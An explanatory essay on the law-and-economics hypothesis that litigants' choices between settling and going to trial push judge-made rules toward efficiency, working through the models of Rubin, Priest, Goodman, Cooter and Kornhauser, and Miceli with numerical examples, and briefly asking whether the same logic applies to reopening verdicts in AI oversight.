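# Does Relitigation Remove Inefficient Legal Rules? The Common-Law Efficiency Hypothesis and Its Application to AI Oversight

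## Precedent, efficiency and the choice between settlement and trial

The common-law efficiency hypothesis is the claim that judge-made law tends toward rules that keep the total cost of accidents, broken contracts and other harms low. It belongs to law and economics, the field that applies economic reasoning to legal rules, and dates from the early 1970s. Later that decade, Paul Rubin, George Priest and John Goodman proposed a more surprising version, in which litigants push the law toward efficiency even if judges have no interest in it. Understanding either version requires knowing how courts make rules and why most disputes never reach a judgment.

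### Common law and precedent

Common law is the law that judges make as they decide cases, as distinct from the statutes that a legislature passes. In England and the United States it covers much of the law of accidents, contracts and property. A legislature can take up any question it likes but, as Miceli (2010) points out in *Judicial versus “Natural” Selection of Legal Rules*, judges can respond only to the disputes that come before them. Even the US Supreme Court, which may turn cases away, has no control over which cases are brought to it.

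According to Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, courts resolve disputes and, in doing so, create rules for later ones. These two functions can be separated, since juries resolve disputes without creating rules and legislatures do the reverse. When a judge explains a decision in a written opinion, other people can use it to predict how courts will treat similar disputes. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or give weight to. Most precedents come from appeal courts, because most trial-court judgments go unpublished. A few recent precedents from a senior court may carry more weight than a larger number of old ones.

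Precedent rarely binds judges completely. A court overrules a precedent when it replaces the earlier rule with another, and over time such changes can transform a whole field of law. Before the nineteenth century, American courts generally applied strict liability to accidents between strangers, so whoever caused the harm paid for it, however careful they had been. During that century negligence became the main rule, and an injurer who had taken reasonable care no longer had to pay.

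None of this can happen without a judgment. In a settlement, the defendant typically pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim, so no court rules on the legal point and the precedents stay the same. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, reports that about 90 per cent of cases in US state courts and over 99 per cent in federal courts end without a trial. Not all of those cases settled, since plaintiffs drop some and judges dismiss or transfer others. But the figures also exclude the many disputes that settle before anyone files a suit.

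### Efficient rules and the cheaper cost avoider

An efficient rule minimises the total cost of harm, of preventing harm and, in some models, of litigation. In Miceli's example, someone can spend $100 on a precaution that removes a one-in-four chance of an accident. If the accident would cause a loss of $500, the expected loss is $125 and the precaution is worth taking. If the loss would be only $300, the expected loss is $75 and the precaution wastes $25. Some accidents are therefore "efficient" in the economist's sense, because preventing them would cost more than the expected loss.

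Whether anyone takes the precaution depends on the rule. Suppose that the person who could spend the $100 is a driver, that the $500 loss would fall on a pedestrian, and that the pedestrian could avoid the accident only at a cost of $200. If courts make drivers pay for such accidents, the driver compares $100 with an expected bill of $125 and takes the precaution. If courts leave the loss on pedestrians, the driver has no reason to spend anything, and the pedestrian will not spend $200 to avoid an expected loss of $125. The first rule costs the pair $100 and the second costs them $125. The first is the efficient rule, and the inefficient one wastes $25 every time the situation recurs. (With a $300 loss the choice of rule would not affect the total, since neither party would take precautions under either rule.)

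The driver in this example is what Guido Calabresi, a founder of law and economics, would call the cheaper cost avoider, meaning the party who can prevent a given harm at the lower cost. That party is not always the one who caused the harm. Landes and Posner describe a laboratory that loses a professional photographer's film while developing it. The photographer sues for the cost of the trip to Africa to take the pictures. The photographer could have carried a second roll, or told the laboratory what the film was worth and paid extra for special care. Either step is probably cheaper than having the laboratory treat every roll as irreplaceable, so the efficient rule leaves most of this loss with the photographer.

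The photographer and the laboratory can also contract around an inefficient rule, while the driver and the pedestrian are strangers who cannot bargain before the accident. If courts adopted the wrong rule, the laboratory could print a limit on its liability in its contracts, and the only loss would be the cost of writing and agreeing on the clause. An inefficient rule does its full harm between strangers, which is why accident law supplies so many of the examples in this literature.

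Efficiency is a narrower standard than justice. An injured pedestrian wants to know who will pay for the accident, while an economist treats its cost as sunk and asks how the ruling will affect the next one. Some critics objected to the efficiency standard itself. Posner's 1973 textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, where the efficiency claim began, defined value by what people are willing to pay. Leff (1974) complained in a review of the book that this made the theory circular, since whatever people bought would count as proof of what they wanted. The complaint has less force against the accident examples, where efficiency means only a lower sum of repair bills, injuries and precautions.

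### Posner's claim of 1973

Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in the textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) that the rules of the common law tend to be efficient. Posner (2003), in *The Economic Approach to Law*, a chapter of the book's sixth edition, called it highly unlikely that every doctrine and decision was efficient. The theory was that, despite exceptions, the goal of "maximizing the wealth of society" explains common-law rules better than anything else does. It did not require judges to think in economic terms. Few judicial opinions mention an economic concept, and Posner thought that many doctrines rested on half-conscious "gropings toward efficiency". Posner expected less efficiency from statutes. Leff found this contrast odd because it implied that a society of rational people had built an almost flawless system of markets and judge-made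 law, yet kept a political process that did almost nothing but harm.

According to Rubin (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Judge Made Law*, Posner argued that judges favour efficient rules because they have little else to aim at. Judges are well insulated from interest groups, and their rulings seldom affect their own fortunes. Their remaining possible goals are efficiency and the redistribution of income, but they lack the tools for redistribution because they cannot tax one group to pay another. Posner wrote in a later edition, which Miceli quotes, that judges can do little about how society slices the pie, so "they might as well concentrate on increasing its size".

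Most economists did not find this convincing. The argument amounts to saying that judges have a taste for efficiency, and economists prefer not to explain behaviour by tastes. They were also used to a different kind of proof. They usually show that competitive markets are efficient by showing that competition leads to efficient outcomes whatever firms intend, not by checking each firm's prices. Posner had instead judged the efficiency of legal doctrines one at a time. Rubin notes that these judgments often depended on costs that nobody had measured.

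Posner acknowledged the gap in 1978, when he and Landes wrote that the economic theory of the common law "has been unable to discover the mechanism that generates these results". The theory needed a process that would act on legal rules roughly as competition acts on firms, even if judges did not seek efficiency. Rubin, Priest and Goodman looked for it in the litigants' choice between settling and going to trial.

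### When a dispute goes to trial

A settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial, so the economic account of litigation starts with the question of why anyone goes to trial. In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Posner (1973) answered by comparing the least the plaintiff will accept with the most the defendant will offer. The plaintiff's minimum is what they expect to receive from a trial after paying for it. The defendant's maximum is what they expect a trial to cost them, including legal fees. If the minimum is above the maximum, no settlement can satisfy both.

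Landes and Posner give the simplest numerical example. If the plaintiff expects to gain 10 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose 7, the defendant will offer no more than 7 and the plaintiff will accept no less than 10, so they go to trial. If the defendant instead expects to lose 15, they settle, because any payment between 10 and 15 leaves both better off than a trial would.

The general form follows in two steps. Let x be the sum at issue. Let pa be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and pb the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let ra and rb be what each side would spend on a trial. The plaintiff expects to net x·pa − ra, and the defendant expects to pay x·pb + rb. A trial happens when the first amount is larger than the second:

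x·pa − ra > x·pb + rb

Moving the costs to one side gives

x(pa − pb) > ra + rb

The parties go to trial when the difference between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the sum at issue, exceeds their combined litigation costs.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70 per cent and the defendant puts it at 40 per cent, their expected awards differ by $30,000, which is more than the combined trial costs of $20,000. The plaintiff wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so they go to trial. If the estimates are 60 and 50 per cent, the difference falls to $10,000 and the parties settle for between $50,000 and $60,000.

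On this account, trials usually happen because of what Posner called "mutual optimism", in which each side rates its own case more highly than the other side does. Parties who agree about the odds have nothing to gain from a trial. Shavell describes a victim who is certain to win $100,000 at a trial that would cost the victim $60,000 and the injurer $65,000. The victim would net $40,000 and the injurer would pay $165,000 in total, so any settlement between those amounts would leave both better off.

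Larger claims are also more likely to go to trial. If the estimates stay at 60 and 50 per cent and the costs at $20,000, but the claim rises from $100,000 to $300,000, the ten-point disagreement is worth $30,000. That exceeds the costs, so the dispute goes to trial. In practice people spend more on bigger cases, which weakens the effect. Landes and Posner assume that spending rises more slowly than the sum at issue, so larger claims still produce more trials. Priest's version of the efficiency argument depends on this link.

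A dispute can produce a judgment only if the plaintiff also finds the claim worth bringing. Suppose Shavell's victim must first spend $45,000 on finding a lawyer and gathering facts. A trial that nets $40,000 would not cover this initial expense, so the victim would not pursue the claim if settlement were impossible. The victim would pursue it if they expected a $90,000 settlement. Such a suit is brought only because it will settle, so no court gets an opportunity to reconsider the rule at issue.

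The model is a simplification, and later writers criticized it. Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, accept two of their criticisms. First, the early models did not work out how each side should respond when its opponent holds a different but equally valid estimate. A defendant facing a very confident plaintiff might reasonably wonder what the plaintiff knows. Second, the early models often assumed that the parties would settle whenever a bargain was available, although people sometimes fail to agree on a price. Both points affect how many disputes go to trial in the model. The efficiency arguments of the 1970s were based on the simpler version.

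### Current and future stakes

So far the parties have cared only about their current stakes, the money each gains or loses from the outcome of this case alone. Some parties also have future stakes, which are what they gain or lose in later disputes because of the precedent set now. A railway that expects many more accidents at its level crossings has large future stakes in a ruling on who must pay for them. The motorist suing it has almost none, because he or she will probably never be in such an accident again.

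Future stakes can lead to a trial even when the parties agree about the odds. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim with costs of $10,000 a side, suppose both parties put the plaintiff's chance of winning at one half. On current stakes alone, the plaintiff will accept $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they settle. Now suppose a win for the plaintiff would change the rule and a loss would leave it alone. The new rule would save the plaintiff $80,000 in later disputes and cost the defendant $20,000. With an even chance of that change, the plaintiff's minimum rises by $40,000 to $80,000, while the defendant's maximum rises by only $10,000 to $70,000. No settlement is possible, so a court will hear the challenge to the rule.

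The result reverses if the two future stakes are swapped. If the new rule would save the plaintiff $20,000 and cost the defendant $80,000, the plaintiff will accept $50,000 and the defendant will pay up to $100,000. They settle easily, and the defendant in effect pays to avoid the precedent. Equal future stakes would raise both figures by the same amount, so they would not affect whether the parties settle. The effect of unequal stakes is one reason some scholars expect the law to favour repeat players, who expect many similar disputes.

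When neither party has a stake in future cases, neither has a financial reason to care what rule emerges. A good precedent then benefits only other people, so the parties will not pay to create it. Landes and Posner point to partial remedies. An outsider with an interest in the rule can file a "friend of the court" brief, and a trade association or a body such as the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, can back a test case on behalf of people who would never sue just to set a precedent.

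Economists and lawyers have disagreed since 1977 about whether litigants, choosing between settlement and trial for their own reasons, bring inefficient rules back to court often enough that judges remove them without aiming at efficiency. The same question arises for AI oversight judgments, which are verdicts by a person or an AI judge on whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. If people could get contested verdicts reopened, would the bad ones disappear?

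## The 1970s argument that litigants remove inefficient rules

Rubin's and Priest's papers appeared one after the other in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1977, and the same journal published Goodman's a year later. All three authors expected litigants to put more pressure on inefficient rules than on efficient ones.

The authors differed about the source of the pressure. Rubin attributed it to parties who expect similar disputes in the future, Priest to the size of the claims that bad rules produce, and Goodman to the money that each side spends in court. An objection that refutes one account may not refute another. Rubin conceded two decades later that the models had not explained why the common law is efficient, perhaps because it is less efficient than Posner had argued. The models did lead economists to study litigants, as well as judges, as a source of legal change.

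### Rubin: both sides expect more disputes

In *Common Law and Statute Law*, Rubin (1982) restated the 1977 model and sorted disputes by whether each party has a "substantial interest in future cases of this sort". The model supports the efficiency hypothesis most strongly when both parties have such an interest.

Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian, whose insurer pays the medical bills and then sues the bus company to recover the money. The insurer covers nearly everyone who walks in the city, and the company runs nearly all the buses, so both expect many more such disputes. The courts currently make pedestrians and their insurers bear these losses, although the bus company could prevent the accidents more cheaply.

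If the courts changed the rule, the insurer would save 900 in future disputes and the bus company would pay 500 more. (These sums are in thousands of dollars and in present value, meaning what the future amounts are worth today.) The inefficient rule therefore costs the two sides together 400 more than the efficient one. A trial would cost each side 40, or 80 in all, and both put the insurer's chance of winning at 0.3. Their joint gain from a trial is:

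0.3 × 400 − 80 = 40

Because the joint gain is positive, no settlement can satisfy both sides. The insurer expects a trial to be worth 0.3 × 900 − 40 = 230, so it will not settle for less. The bus company expects a trial to cost it 0.3 × 500 + 40 = 190, so it will not offer more. The damages in the present case do not affect this gap of 40, because the two sides agree about the odds and every extra 100 in damages would therefore add 30 to both figures.

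A settlement resolves only one accident, so the rule would stay in place and cause waste in every later accident. Economists call this kind of waste a deadweight loss, meaning a loss to one party that is nobody else's gain. In Rubin's account, an inefficient rule leads to more trials because the parties cannot bargain away these future losses when they settle the present case.

The insurer will probably lose, but Rubin assumes that a lost challenge leaves the rule exactly as strong as before. When the next pedestrian is injured, the odds and the sums are the same, so the insurer sues again. The chance that the rule survives five challenges is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17 per cent. The chance that it survives ten is under 3 per cent. Changing the rule takes a little over three trials on average, at a total cost of about 267, which is less than the 400 that the change saves.

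Now suppose the insurer has won and the efficient rule is in force. The bus company would save 500 if it could bring back the old rule, but the insurer would lose 900. Even if the company has the same 0.3 chance of winning, the joint gain from a trial is now negative:

0.3 × (−400) − 80 = −200

The company would accept any settlement above 110, and the insurer would pay up to 310 to avoid a trial. They settle, so no court can restore the inefficient rule. The odds and legal costs are the same as before, and judges have shown no preference for efficiency. The rule changes only from inefficient to efficient because the parties take challenges to the inefficient rule to judgment and settle challenges to the efficient one.

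This process removes an inefficient rule only if the waste exceeds the legal costs divided by the chance of winning. In the example, that threshold is 80 ÷ 0.3, or about 267. A rule that wasted 200 would survive. The rule that wastes 400 would also survive if the insurer's chance of winning were 0.1, because the threshold would rise to 800. In a 1982 article, Rubin accepts that the movement toward efficiency will be incomplete.

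The example also depends on a strong assumption about precedent. As Landes and Posner explain, Rubin's model treats a rule as all or nothing. If courts are more likely than not to side with the bus company, everyone behaves as if the company will never have to pay. A single win for the insurer then reverses everyone's expectations, however many earlier decisions went the other way, so that win is worth the full 400. Landes and Posner thought that precedents usually change in small steps and that a failed challenge strengthens a bad rule.

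### The parties must stand for everyone the rule affects

Litigants consider only their own costs, not those of everyone the rule affects. In the example, the litigants' costs match the total because the insurer covers nearly all pedestrians and the company runs nearly all buses.

Suppose instead that the insurer covers only a tenth of the city's pedestrians. Its future saving from the efficient rule falls from 900 to 90, while the bus company would still lose 500. The joint gain from a trial becomes 0.3 × (90 − 500) − 80, or −203, so the case settles. The rule is just as wasteful as before, because the other nine-tenths of pedestrians still bear their losses, but neither party has a reason to consider those losses when deciding whether to settle.

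Rubin's general condition is that the law moves toward efficiency if each party to the lawsuit represents everyone who will be on the same side in future disputes. The two parties need to be representative to a similar degree. Their gains and losses from a change in the rule will still differ, because the old rule is inefficient only if one side would gain more from the change than the other would lose.

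Some disputes come close to meeting this condition. Landes and Posner discuss rescues at sea, where a ship in distress may have no time to agree on a price with its rescuer. If courts awarded rescuers nothing, fewer ships would stop to help, and shipowners would spend too much on avoiding danger. The parties to such a dispute may both be shipping companies, each as likely to need a rescue in future as to provide one. Each company then has an interest in how the rule works for both sides.

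Often only one party expects to be back in court. Suppose an efficient rule makes a railway pay for accidents at its level crossings. Changing the rule would save the railway 500 in future and cost future motorists 900. The motorist in the present case expects no more such accidents, so neither party counts the 900. With the same odds and legal costs as before, the parties' joint gain from a trial is 0.3 × 500 − 80 = 70, so they go to court. Sooner or later the railway wins. The next injured motorist has no future stake in reversing the decision, so the two sides settle and the inefficient rule stays.

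Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2005) argue in *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* that the outcome of Rubin's one-sided case depends on who is currently liable. A repeat player who is liable has a reason to litigate, but a one-shot party who is liable does not. Precedents therefore come to favour the repeat player, whether or not the result is efficient. If the motorist, the one-shot party, could avoid the harm at lower cost, the same process would produce the efficient rule, but only by coincidence.

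Rubin noted that the model predicts that judge-made law will protect monopolies, because any one customer has less to gain from ending a monopoly than the monopolist has from keeping it. Some writers believed that the common law had opposed monopolies, but Rubin replied that this was probably a myth. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England, for example, the courts' apparent support for competition may have reflected a struggle between Parliament and the Crown over who could grant monopolies.

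In the remaining case, neither party has a future stake, so the joint gain from a trial is −80. The parties therefore settle, and the rule stays in place whether or not it is efficient. This is a serious limitation, because most people injured in an accident do not expect to have another one like it. Landes and Posner observe that requiring both parties to have future stakes seems, at first glance, to confine the theory mainly to disputes involving businesses and government agencies.

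### Priest: inefficient rules lead to larger claims

Priest's version does not require the parties to have a stake in future cases. They can be two strangers who will never litigate again and do not care what rule their case produces. They go to trial because of mutual optimism about the outcome.

In this argument, an inefficient rule puts liability on the party who would have to spend more to prevent the harm. That party takes fewer precautions than the other would have, so there are more accidents and the average accident does more damage. More accidents lead to more disputes, and greater damage raises the sum at stake in each. Disputes over larger sums are more likely to go to trial, so parties litigate inefficient rules more often than efficient ones.

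Suppose the typical claim is $100,000 under an efficient rule and $200,000 under an inefficient one, and a trial costs the two sides $20,000 in total. Under the efficient rule, the parties go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Under the inefficient rule, a difference of more than 10 points is enough because more money is at stake. If 10 per cent of litigant pairs disagree by more than 20 points and 20 per cent disagree by more than 10, then 10 per cent of disputes will go to trial under the efficient rule and 20 per cent under the inefficient one.

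If the parties instead spent $40,000 on the larger claim, the trial rates would be equal, and inefficient rules would reach court more often only because they cause more accidents.

Priest's next step is to show what these trial rates do to the law as a whole. Take 100 efficient rules and 100 inefficient ones, and assume that each rule gives rise to one dispute in a given period. At the rates above, parties litigate 10 of the efficient rules and 20 of the inefficient ones. Now suppose that judges choose between the efficient and the inefficient rule by tossing a coin. They replace 5 of the 10 efficient rules with inefficient ones, and 10 of the 20 inefficient rules with efficient ones. The number of efficient rules becomes:

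100 − 5 + 10 = 105

The number of inefficient rules falls to 95. Judges chose the efficient rule in 15 of the 30 trials and the inefficient rule in the other 15, so the improvement comes entirely from the parties bringing twice as many inefficient rules to trial as efficient ones.

Priest went further and argued that the law could become more efficient even if judges were hostile to efficiency. The example bears this out up to a point. If judges choose the efficient rule only 40 per cent of the time, they overturn 6 of the 10 efficient rules that come before them and replace 8 of the 20 inefficient ones. The number of efficient rules still rises, to 102. But if they choose it only 30 per cent of the time, they overturn 7 and replace 6, and the number falls to 99. More frequent challenges can outweigh some judicial hostility, although how much depends on the difference in trial rates. (Padre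 and Rêgo (2024), in *The Role of Judges in Selecting Efficient Norms*, conclude from a more recent model that efficiency depends predominantly on the judges.)

Landes and Posner note that Priest's conclusion assumes that the initial share of efficient rules is no higher than the share judges produce in their rulings. In the example, both shares are one half. If 180 of the 200 rules were efficient at the outset instead, the same trial rates would lead parties to litigate 18 efficient rules and 4 inefficient ones. Judges deciding by coin toss would replace 9 efficient rules with inefficient ones and 2 inefficient rules with efficient ones, leaving 173 efficient rules. The long-run mix therefore depends on judges as well as litigants.

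These calculations treat each ruling as independent of earlier ones. In Priest's model, judges announce the efficient rule in a constant share of trials, regardless of which rule is in force or how long it has stood. Landes and Posner considered this assumption a conceptual error because it removes the influence of precedent from a theory of precedent. However, it does isolate the effect of selective litigation.

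Priest's account also implies that uncontested rules tend to be efficient, as Fon and colleagues point out. A long period without litigation would then be evidence in a rule's favour. Rubin's model does not support that inference. A rule that mainly affects one-shot parties may stay out of court because nobody has a reason to pay for a new precedent, even if the rule is very wasteful.

Another difficulty is that some inefficient rules waste money by encouraging too much precaution rather than increasing harm. If courts refused to pay rescuers at sea, shipowners would spend more on safety and might avoid dangerous routes. The rule would be wasteful, but the extra spending would tend to reduce accidents. Priest's mechanism works best against rules that allow too many accidents, and it may do little about rules that make people too careful.

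Depoorter and Rubin, in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, describe Priest's model as an extension of Rubin's. It certainly covers far more disputes, since it applies to any accident between strangers. But the two models disagree about why trials happen. Rubin's parties hold identical views of the odds and go to trial over the future, while Priest's have no interest in the future and go to trial because they disagree about the odds. (Priest later returned to the question of which disputes reach trial in work with Benjamin Klein.)

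### Goodman: the side with more to gain spends more

Rubin and Priest both treated legal spending as more or less fixed, and neither allowed it to affect who wins. In Goodman's model, each side chooses how much to spend based on what it expects the other to do, and spending more improves its chance of winning. Inefficient rules disappear in his model because the side defending them loses in court, even if parties do not litigate them more often than efficient ones.

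The more a party stands to gain, the more it will spend. Barzel (2000) illustrates this in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, an article on contract law. Someone who hopes to win $100,000 will pay up to $1,000 for each percentage point added to the chance of winning, while someone who hopes to win $1 million will pay up to $10,000. The second person will hire better lawyers and more expert witnesses, and will pursue arguments that the first would drop.

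When both sides have future stakes, the efficient rule has an advantage because, by definition, the side that benefits from it gains more than the other side loses. In the bus example, the insurer stands to gain 900 and the company to lose 500, so the insurer has a reason to outspend the company.

The size of the advantage depends on how much spending raises the chance of winning. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each side then chooses the best response to the other's budget, they will spend in proportion to their stakes. The insurer spends about 207 and the bus company about 115, and the insurer wins with a probability of 900 ÷ 1,400, or 64 per cent. The result is the same if the efficient rule is already in force and the company is trying to overturn it, because each side has the same amount at stake as before.

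Even if the insurer loses a case, the efficient rule is still worth more to it than the inefficient rule is to the company, so the insurer has a reason to outspend the company again in the next dispute.

The advantage shrinks when the present case is large compared with the future stakes. Damages raise both sides' stakes equally, because the plaintiff gains what the defendant loses. If the insurer were also claiming 4,000 in damages, the total stakes would be 4,900 for the insurer and 4,500 for the company, and the insurer's chance of winning would fall to 52 per cent. Goodman's mechanism should therefore be strongest in test cases, where the damages are small and the precedent is worth a lot.

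Competitive spending is wasteful. Landes and Posner pointed out that if both sides halved their budgets, the odds would stay the same and both would be better off. Parties sometimes agree not to dispute certain facts or to limit the number of issues, but Landes and Posner did not think this happened often enough to change the analysis.

The cost of litigation also affects whether a trial takes place. In the illustration without damages, the two sides would together spend about 321. If the inefficient rule is in force, a trial has a 64 per cent chance of producing a joint gain of 400, so the expected gain is only 257. Parties who agreed about the odds would therefore settle. The spending advantage can influence the outcome of a trial, but something else, such as mutual optimism, may be needed to bring the parties to court.

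Rubin argues that Goodman's model, like the 1977 one, requires each litigant to represent everyone with an interest on that side. If the insurer covers only a tenth of the city's pedestrians, its future stake is 90 against the company's 500, and its chance of winning in the illustration drops from 64 to 15 per cent. The process now favours the inefficient rule, because spending depends on the litigants' own stakes and not those of everyone the rule affects.

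### Barzel's objection to Goodman

Barzel disputes Goodman's treatment of unequal parties. Goodman recognised that a single seller with many buyers has different interests from any one buyer. Barzel argues that Goodman drew the wrong conclusion from this, because the seller's interest is closer to the total value to society.

Barzel makes the point in a footnote without developing it, but one way to defend it is to consider prices. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units of a product each year. Defects cost the average buyer $9, and the firm could prevent them for $5 a unit. If courts make buyers bear the loss, a buyer who sues has perhaps $9 a year at stake in the rule. The firm appears to have $5,000 a year at stake, so on this view it will easily outspend the buyer and the inefficient rule will survive.

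But the firm also sets the price. Buyers who know that the firm will bear the loss should be willing to pay up to $9 more per unit. The firm could then collect up to $9,000 more a year and spend $5,000 on preventing defects, so the efficient rule could leave it up to $4,000 better off. The firm has a larger interest in the rule than any individual buyer because the rule affects all 1,000 of its sales. A large stake on one side is therefore not always a reason to expect bad law.

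This defence works only if buyers understand the rule and the price can adjust to it. A pedestrian hit by a bus has bought nothing from the bus company, and the company cannot charge pedestrians for making its buses safer. Between strangers, the party with the larger stake may still benefit from an inefficient rule. Barzel's analysis concerns contracts, and the article says that Rubin's and Priest's arguments do not apply to contract law, where the parties decide which rights to give up. The objection therefore weakens Goodman's reasoning about buyers and sellers more than it weakens the case for a spending effect in accident law.

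Barzel also proposed a form of selective litigation that removes unclear rules. Suppose a contract does not specify how much impurity a shipment may contain, and the courts apply the "prevailing industry standard". Traders who disagree about what that standard is will keep going to court until a judge settles the question by naming a figure, such as a number of parts per thousand. Barzel expected this to happen under any principle that judges followed consistently. A rule could therefore stop attracting lawsuits because it had become clear, whether or not it placed the loss on the cheaper cost avoider.

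### What each model assumes

The models differ most in their assumptions about a failed attempt to change the rule. Rubin's challengers can keep trying because losing costs them only their legal fees. In Priest's model, the next judge ignores the earlier result. In Goodman's, the loser may still have more to gain from the next case than the winner does.

| | Rubin (1977) | Priest (1977) | Goodman (1978) |
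|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Both sides have future stakes, and each represents everyone on its side | The parties have current stakes only, which are larger under inefficient rules | Both sides have future stakes, and the side that gains from the efficient rule has more to win |
| **Judges** | They need not favour efficiency, but a challenger has some chance of winning, and one win replaces the rule | They choose the efficient rule in a constant share of trials | They need not favour efficiency, but the parties' spending influences them |
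| **Spending** | Fixed, with no effect on who wins | Fixed, or rising more slowly than the sum at issue, with no effect on who wins | Each side chooses its own, and spending more improves its chance of winning |
| **Effect of a lost challenge** | None: the rule is no stronger than before | None: judges' later choices do not depend on earlier rulings | The side with more to gain still has a reason to outspend its opponent next time |

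## The view that the outcome depends on the judges

Priest's example, in which 100 efficient rules became 105, covered only one round of litigation. If later rounds kept adding efficient rules until no inefficient ones remained, it would hardly matter who the judges were. Economists who followed the process through later rounds found that it usually stops before then, and that the stopping point depends on the judges as well as the litigants.

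### Cooter and Kornhauser's steady state

The legal economists Cooter and Kornhauser (1980), in *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges*, treated legal change as a Markov process, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. In their model, the chance that a court replaces a rule depends on which rule is in force, but not on the rule's age or on how many courts have upheld it.

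As Miceli explains, Cooter and Kornhauser also assumed that judges were completely unbiased. They found that selective litigation raises the share of efficient rules but removes all the inefficient ones only under special conditions.

Priest's example shows why. With the same trial rates and judges who decide by coin toss, courts replace 5 per cent of the efficient rules and 10 per cent of the inefficient ones in each period. As efficient rules become more common, courts replace more of them and fewer inefficient ones. With 200 rules in all, the mix reaches a steady state at about 133 efficient rules and 67 inefficient ones, when courts convert between six and seven rules in each direction per period.

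If 100 rules start out efficient, the number rises to 119 after five rounds and 127 after ten, and it eventually approaches 133. If 180 start out efficient, the number falls toward 133. The starting number has no effect in the long run, although it mattered a great deal in the one-round example.

Even in the steady state, courts keep replacing efficient rules with inefficient ones and vice versa. An efficient rule lasts 20 periods on average and an inefficient one lasts 10, so the efficient rule governs any given legal question about two-thirds of the time.

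Inefficient rules disappear completely only if courts stop overturning efficient ones. Courts would stop if parties never litigated efficient rules, as in Rubin's example of the insurer and the bus company. In Priest's model, however, the parties are strangers who sometimes disagree about the odds of winning even under an efficient rule, so some efficient rules will always be at risk of being overturned.

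### Miceli's formula and the threshold for biased judges

Miceli's version has only two rules but allows judges to favour either of them. Let rule 1 be the efficient rule and rule 2 the inefficient one. Let a1 and a2 be the chances that parties litigate each rule in a given period. Let p12 be the chance that a judge who hears a case under rule 1 replaces it with rule 2, and p21 the chance that a judge replaces rule 2 with rule 1. If x is the present share of rule 1, its share in the next period is:

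x − x·a1·p12 + (1 − x)·a2·p21

The second term is the share of rules that courts change from efficient to inefficient, and the third is the share that they change the other way. In the steady state the two are equal. Writing s1 for the steady-state share of rule 1 gives:

s1·a1·p12 = (1 − s1)·a2·p21

s1 = a2·p21 / (a1·p12 + a2·p21)

With litigation rates of 10 and 20 per cent and judges who decide at random, the share of efficient rules is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or two-thirds, as before. Now suppose that judges replace efficient rules with probability 0.8 and inefficient ones with probability 0.2. The share becomes:

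(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3

Parties still bring inefficient rules to court twice as often, yet two-thirds of the law ends up inefficient.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The ratio of efficient to inefficient rules equals a2/a1, which depends on the litigants, multiplied by p21/p12, which depends on the judges. With random judges, the ratio is 2 × 1, or two efficient rules for every inefficient one. With the biased judges, it is 2 × 1/4, or one efficient rule for every two inefficient ones. If judges never replace an efficient rule, as in the purest form of Posner's theory, every rule eventually becomes efficient. This is true even if parties litigate efficient rules more often, as long as inefficient ones sometimes reach court.

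Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, describes bias as a feature of the judiciary as a whole. Some judges favour one rule, the rest favour the other, and the outcome depends on how many there are of each. Let d be the fraction of judges who are biased against the efficient rule. Leaving precedent aside for the moment, p12 equals d and p21 equals 1 − d. Efficient rules then make up more than half of the law if a2(1 − d) is greater than a1·d, which means:

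d < a2 / (a1 + a2)

When the two kinds of rule are equally common, the right-hand side is the chance that a litigated case involves an inefficient rule. Efficient rules therefore prevail only if the fraction of judges biased against them is below that chance, which is two-thirds in the example. This means judges must choose efficient rules more than one-third of the time, which is why, in the earlier calculations with hostile judges, efficient rules became more common when judges chose them 40 per cent of the time but less common at 30 per cent.

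Padre and Rêgo reach a starker result, that the long-run share of efficient rules equals the share of judges who favour efficiency. In their model, a trial is a contest between a current rule and a proposed one. Judges dislike effort, so they sometimes keep the current rule when they prefer the alternative. This reluctance protects efficient and inefficient rules equally, so it does not change the long-run share.

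In the model, parties litigate efficient and inefficient rules equally often. Miceli's formula gives the same answer, a share of 1 − d, when a1 equals a2. Padre and Rêgo's result therefore shows how the law would develop without selective litigation, but it does not show whether selective litigation occurs. If 60 per cent of judges favour efficiency, their model gives a 60 per cent share of efficient rules. If parties also litigate inefficient rules twice as often as efficient ones, Miceli's formula gives 75 per cent.

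The table applies the formula to different judiciaries and litigation rates. Each entry is the steady-state share of efficient rules.

| Judges biased against efficient rules | Parties litigate inefficient rules half as often as efficient ones | Equally often | Twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
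| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 80 per cent of judges are biased against efficient rules, parties would have to litigate inefficient rules four times as often as efficient ones just to keep the two equal in number.

### Why the strength of precedent cancels out

These calculations assume that judges are free to replace any rule they dislike. To allow for precedent, Miceli adds a probability, R, that a judge upholds the existing rule regardless of his or her own preference. Courts then make only a fraction, 1 − R, of the changes they would otherwise have made. The steady-state condition becomes:

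s1·a1·p12·(1 − R) = (1 − s1)·a2·p21·(1 − R)

The factor 1 − R appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the same formula for s1. Precedent protects good and bad rules equally, so it slows changes in both directions by the same factor.

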